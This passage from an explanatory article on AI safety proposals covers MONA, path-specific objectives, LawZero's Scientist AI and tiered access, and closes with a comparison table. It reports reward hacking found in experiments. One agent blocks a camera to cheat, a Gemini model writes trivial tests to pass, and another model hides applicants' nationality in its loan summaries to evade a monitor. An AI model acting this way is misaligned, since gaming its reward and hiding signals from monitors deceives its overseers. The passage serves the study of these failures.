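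One of the three test environments, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent gets one point for pushing a box into the hole and loses 0.01 points for every move. A camera watches the hole and ends the game when it sees a box go in. The agent can cheat by using a box to block the camera's view and then pushing both boxes in. An agent that plays honestly in five moves earns 0.95 points, while one that cheats in 15 moves earns 1.85.

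Ordinary training credits the camera-blocking move with the points that come later, so the agent learns to cheat. Under MONA, the move gets only −0.01 plus whatever approval the overseer gives it, and the agent doesn't learn to cheat. The approval came from a policy that already behaved correctly, which is a better guide than most real overseers would have. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, they could still get good behaviour by letting the agent plan a few steps ahead.

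In the other two environments, the agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. In one, it wrote test cases for a programming problem and then code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but so simple that bad code could pass them, such as a set in which every answer was the same. With MONA, its measured reward was lower, but its code did better on a thorough set of hidden tests.

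In the third environment, the model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan using only the rewritten text. Farquhar and colleagues had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, whereas cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. After ordinary training, the model hid nationality in the tone of its summaries. In one example, it described an English applicant's finances more negatively than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant. Changing only the nationalities greatly reduced this model's score but not that of the MONA model, which scored about as high as possible without using nationality.

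The loan experiment was meant to show a model learning to evade a monitor that penalised any mention of nationality. But in one run the researchers accidentally rewarded these mentions, and the model still hid them. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training. The experiment therefore supports the claim that ordinary training can produce hidden signals more than the claim that monitoring causes them.

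MONA works only if approval doesn't depend on outcomes. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on a frozen model's later loan decisions, the agent learned to signal nationality to that model.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) looked at released data from a neural-network version of that environment. The ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time. The MONA agent never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath then replaced the ideal overseer with a trained classifier. The best resulting agent did not cheat either, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. These were pilot runs of at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the agents may have needed more training.

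MONA doesn't prevent bad behaviour that takes only one step, such as flattery. The bluff in the war game is a single action, so MONA would prevent it only if the overseer disapproved of bluffing. The agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about how useful its current action is. A model may also have long-term plans from pretraining, and MONA wouldn't reward these plans but might not remove them.

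The main drawback is that agents won't learn good strategies that their overseers can't understand. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of January 2025, because developers could still detect and fix most reward hacking. That advice may not apply to agents that now work unsupervised on much longer tasks.

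### Closing off a route

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes a method for removing an agent's incentive to get results in certain ways without limiting how far ahead it plans. It can be drawn as a diagram in which two routes of arrows lead from the agent's action to its reward. One passes through ordinary facts, such as whether a user finds a news article. The other passes through something "delicate", such as the user's political beliefs, which are easy to manipulate and hard to define a good reward for.

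Training scores the agent as if the arrow from its action to the delicate part did not exist:

score of action a = expected reward from a, with the delicate part as it would have been after a default action.

The agent can know perfectly well that it could change a user's beliefs, but it earns nothing by doing so.

In one of their examples, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns one point. The short path earns ten, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent could push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short path. If the person's position is treated as the delicate part, training scores the short path as if the person were still there. The short path is then worth nothing, so the agent has no reason to push the person and goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, though, the agent will take the short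 path, and it has no reason to pull them out.

The same method would stop the bluff in the war game if the developer made the opponent's decision the delicate part and honest play the default. Training then scores a weak player as if the opponent attacks whatever she does, so she gets nothing for defending and one point for retreating. It scores a strong player as if the opponent holds back, so she gets three points for defending and two for retreating. Both types therefore do best by playing honestly. But a tutor trained this way, with pupils' beliefs as the delicate part, would have no incentive to teach them anything.

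Path-specific objectives remove the incentive to influence the delicate part, but they don't prevent side effects on it. In an experiment with a simulated recommender system, ten types of user became more interested in whatever topics they saw. Three versions of the method slowed this drift in tastes without making recommendations noticeably less accurate, and added less than 15% to the training time. But tastes still drifted, somewhat even when the recommendations were random. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the method is safe only where unintended influence is unlikely to do much damage.

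The developer also needs a causal diagram of the agent's surroundings, a way to measure the delicate part, and a moral judgement about what counts as delicate. For plans of more than one step, the developer generally can't learn from experiments what would have happened to the delicate part after the default action, and so has to simulate it or make further assumptions. The method therefore requires the developer to reason counterfactually even if the agent doesn't.

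### A causal model without goals

LawZero's main project goes further in the same direction. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues propose building a very capable causal model of the world, including people and other AI systems, and withholding goals from it. They describe agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and the means to affect the world. The Scientist AI is supposed to have a great deal of intelligence and as little as possible of the other two.

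It has two main components. A generator proposes hypotheses and explanations, such as that a patient's fever comes from an infection, and an estimator assigns each one a probability. Only the estimator has to be neutral, because it checks the generator's output even when that output is biased or misleading.

The developers would also label the training text by source. They would record "The Earth is flat" as something a certain person wrote, and the estimator would have to infer whether it was true. This should teach the system to explain what people say, including their goals and lies, without imitating them.

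The most important requirement is consequence invariance, which means that nothing in the estimator's training may depend on what its predictions lead to. Suppose a newspaper will publish the estimator's forecast of whether a bank will fail this month. If the forecast is 5%, depositors stay calm and the chance of failure is 5%. If it is 99%, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance is 99%. Both forecasts are accurate, but the result is easier to predict after the second, which has an average squared error of 0.0099 instead of 0.0475. If training rewarded the estimator for matching what later happened, it could therefore learn to announce 99% and cause bank runs, even though nobody had given it a goal.

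Fornasiere and colleagues would avoid this by training the estimator only on hypothetical questions, such as how likely the bank would be to fail if the estimator answered 5%, or if it answered 99%. The estimator should answer 5% to the first and 99% to the second, and it has no incentive to favor either outcome. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes that separate code then choose which forecast to release, using rules that people can inspect.

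These questions are counterfactual in the everyday sense, because most of them are about answers that the estimator never gives. The depositors will see only one forecast, so nobody can observe how they would have reacted to the others. On Pearl's ladder, though, the questions are interventional, since answering them doesn't require working backwards from what happened, and Bengio and colleagues write them with "do". Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that getting the estimator to answer such questions accurately is an open problem. The safety of the Scientist AI thus depends on reasoning that other proposals would remove.

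Bengio and colleagues also argue mathematically that training is unlikely to produce an estimator with dangerous hidden goals. Group all the possible estimators by how well they fit the training objective. Let R be the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training, and let C be the most by which training can multiply that share. Then

probability of a dangerous estimator ≤ C × R.

If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. They expect R to be tiny because a dangerous estimator would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and they expect C to be small because nothing in training rewards that coordination. However, nobody has measured either number. The inequality follows almost directly from how they define C, so the argument depends on the informal case that R and C are small.

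LawZero says this safety case does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or larger agents built on top of the estimator. There is also no finished algorithm for labelling text by source, only a list of requirements.

Critics doubt that withholding goals from one component achieves much. Raymond D points out that a classifier that rates chess moves becomes a chess player once somebody plays its highest-rated move. Someone could also ask the Scientist AI how likely each of 100 emails is to trick an official into revealing a password, and then send the one it rates highest. Its designers plan to use the estimator as a guardrail that blocks answers likely to cause serious harm. That could stop the emails, but only if the estimator estimates the harm correctly. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* argues that the system would run into the same alignment failures as agents.

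Fornasiere and colleagues also suggest barring the public from asking how agents behave, such as what an expert chemist would do in the user's position to make LSD. Like STEM AI, this withholds knowledge of people, but from users instead of from the model. A strict bar would also block some useful questions. For example, they want the Scientist AI to answer whether a policy would reduce carbon emissions, which depends on how drivers, companies and voters respond. The designers would have to decide which questions about behaviour to allow, and a ban on asking about named individuals or experts would block far fewer useful questions than a ban on asking about people at all.

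### Full access for a few

Fornasiere and colleagues expect that access to the Scientist AI will need to be restricted and regulated. A developer of ordinary models could similarly give the public a model that lacks knowledge of dangerous subjects and give vetted users a complete one. A virologist at an approved laboratory could then use causal knowledge about viruses that the public could not.

Selective gradient masking could produce both versions in a single training run. The developer would keep the reserved part of the network for vetted users and set it to zero for everyone else. Data filtering would require training two models.

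Rathi and Radford found that models trained on text with medical content filtered out learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did, even though they knew less about medicine. A public model could therefore combine filtering with refusal training, so that somebody who got around the refusals would still learn little about the withheld subject.

This arrangement mainly defends against misuse. The full model still exists, and vetting users does not remove any harmful goals it may have. Someone could steal the model or take over a vetted user's account. Vetting also excludes some people with good reasons to use the full model, such as a doctor in a small clinic who doesn't have time to apply.

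Tiered access would work much less well for causal reasoning as a whole, because a public version without it would be a poor product for most customers.

### The five designs compared

| Design | What is withheld | What is kept | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance of people or of AI tests | Causal knowledge about chosen subjects | Causal reasoning about everything else | Filtering works for medicine and biological threats; nobody has shown that it works for people | The model can learn about people from its users, or recognise a test from clues in it |
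| MONA | Rewards for plans whose steps the overseer doesn't approve | Causal knowledge, and plans the overseer understands | Less reward hacking in three small environments | Harmful single steps, and overseers who approve the wrong things |
| Path-specific objectives | The incentive to get results through chosen routes | Causal knowledge, and influence through other routes | Slower drift in simulated users' tastes | Harmful side effects, and a wrong causal diagram |
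| Scientist AI | Goals, and most means of acting | A broad causal model, including of people | A mathematical argument with unmeasured quantities | Wrong answers to hypothetical questions, and users who turn predictions into plans |
| Tiered access | Chosen subjects, from the public only | Everything, for vetted users | Filtered models that also learn to refuse | Theft, bad vetting, and the full model's own behaviour |
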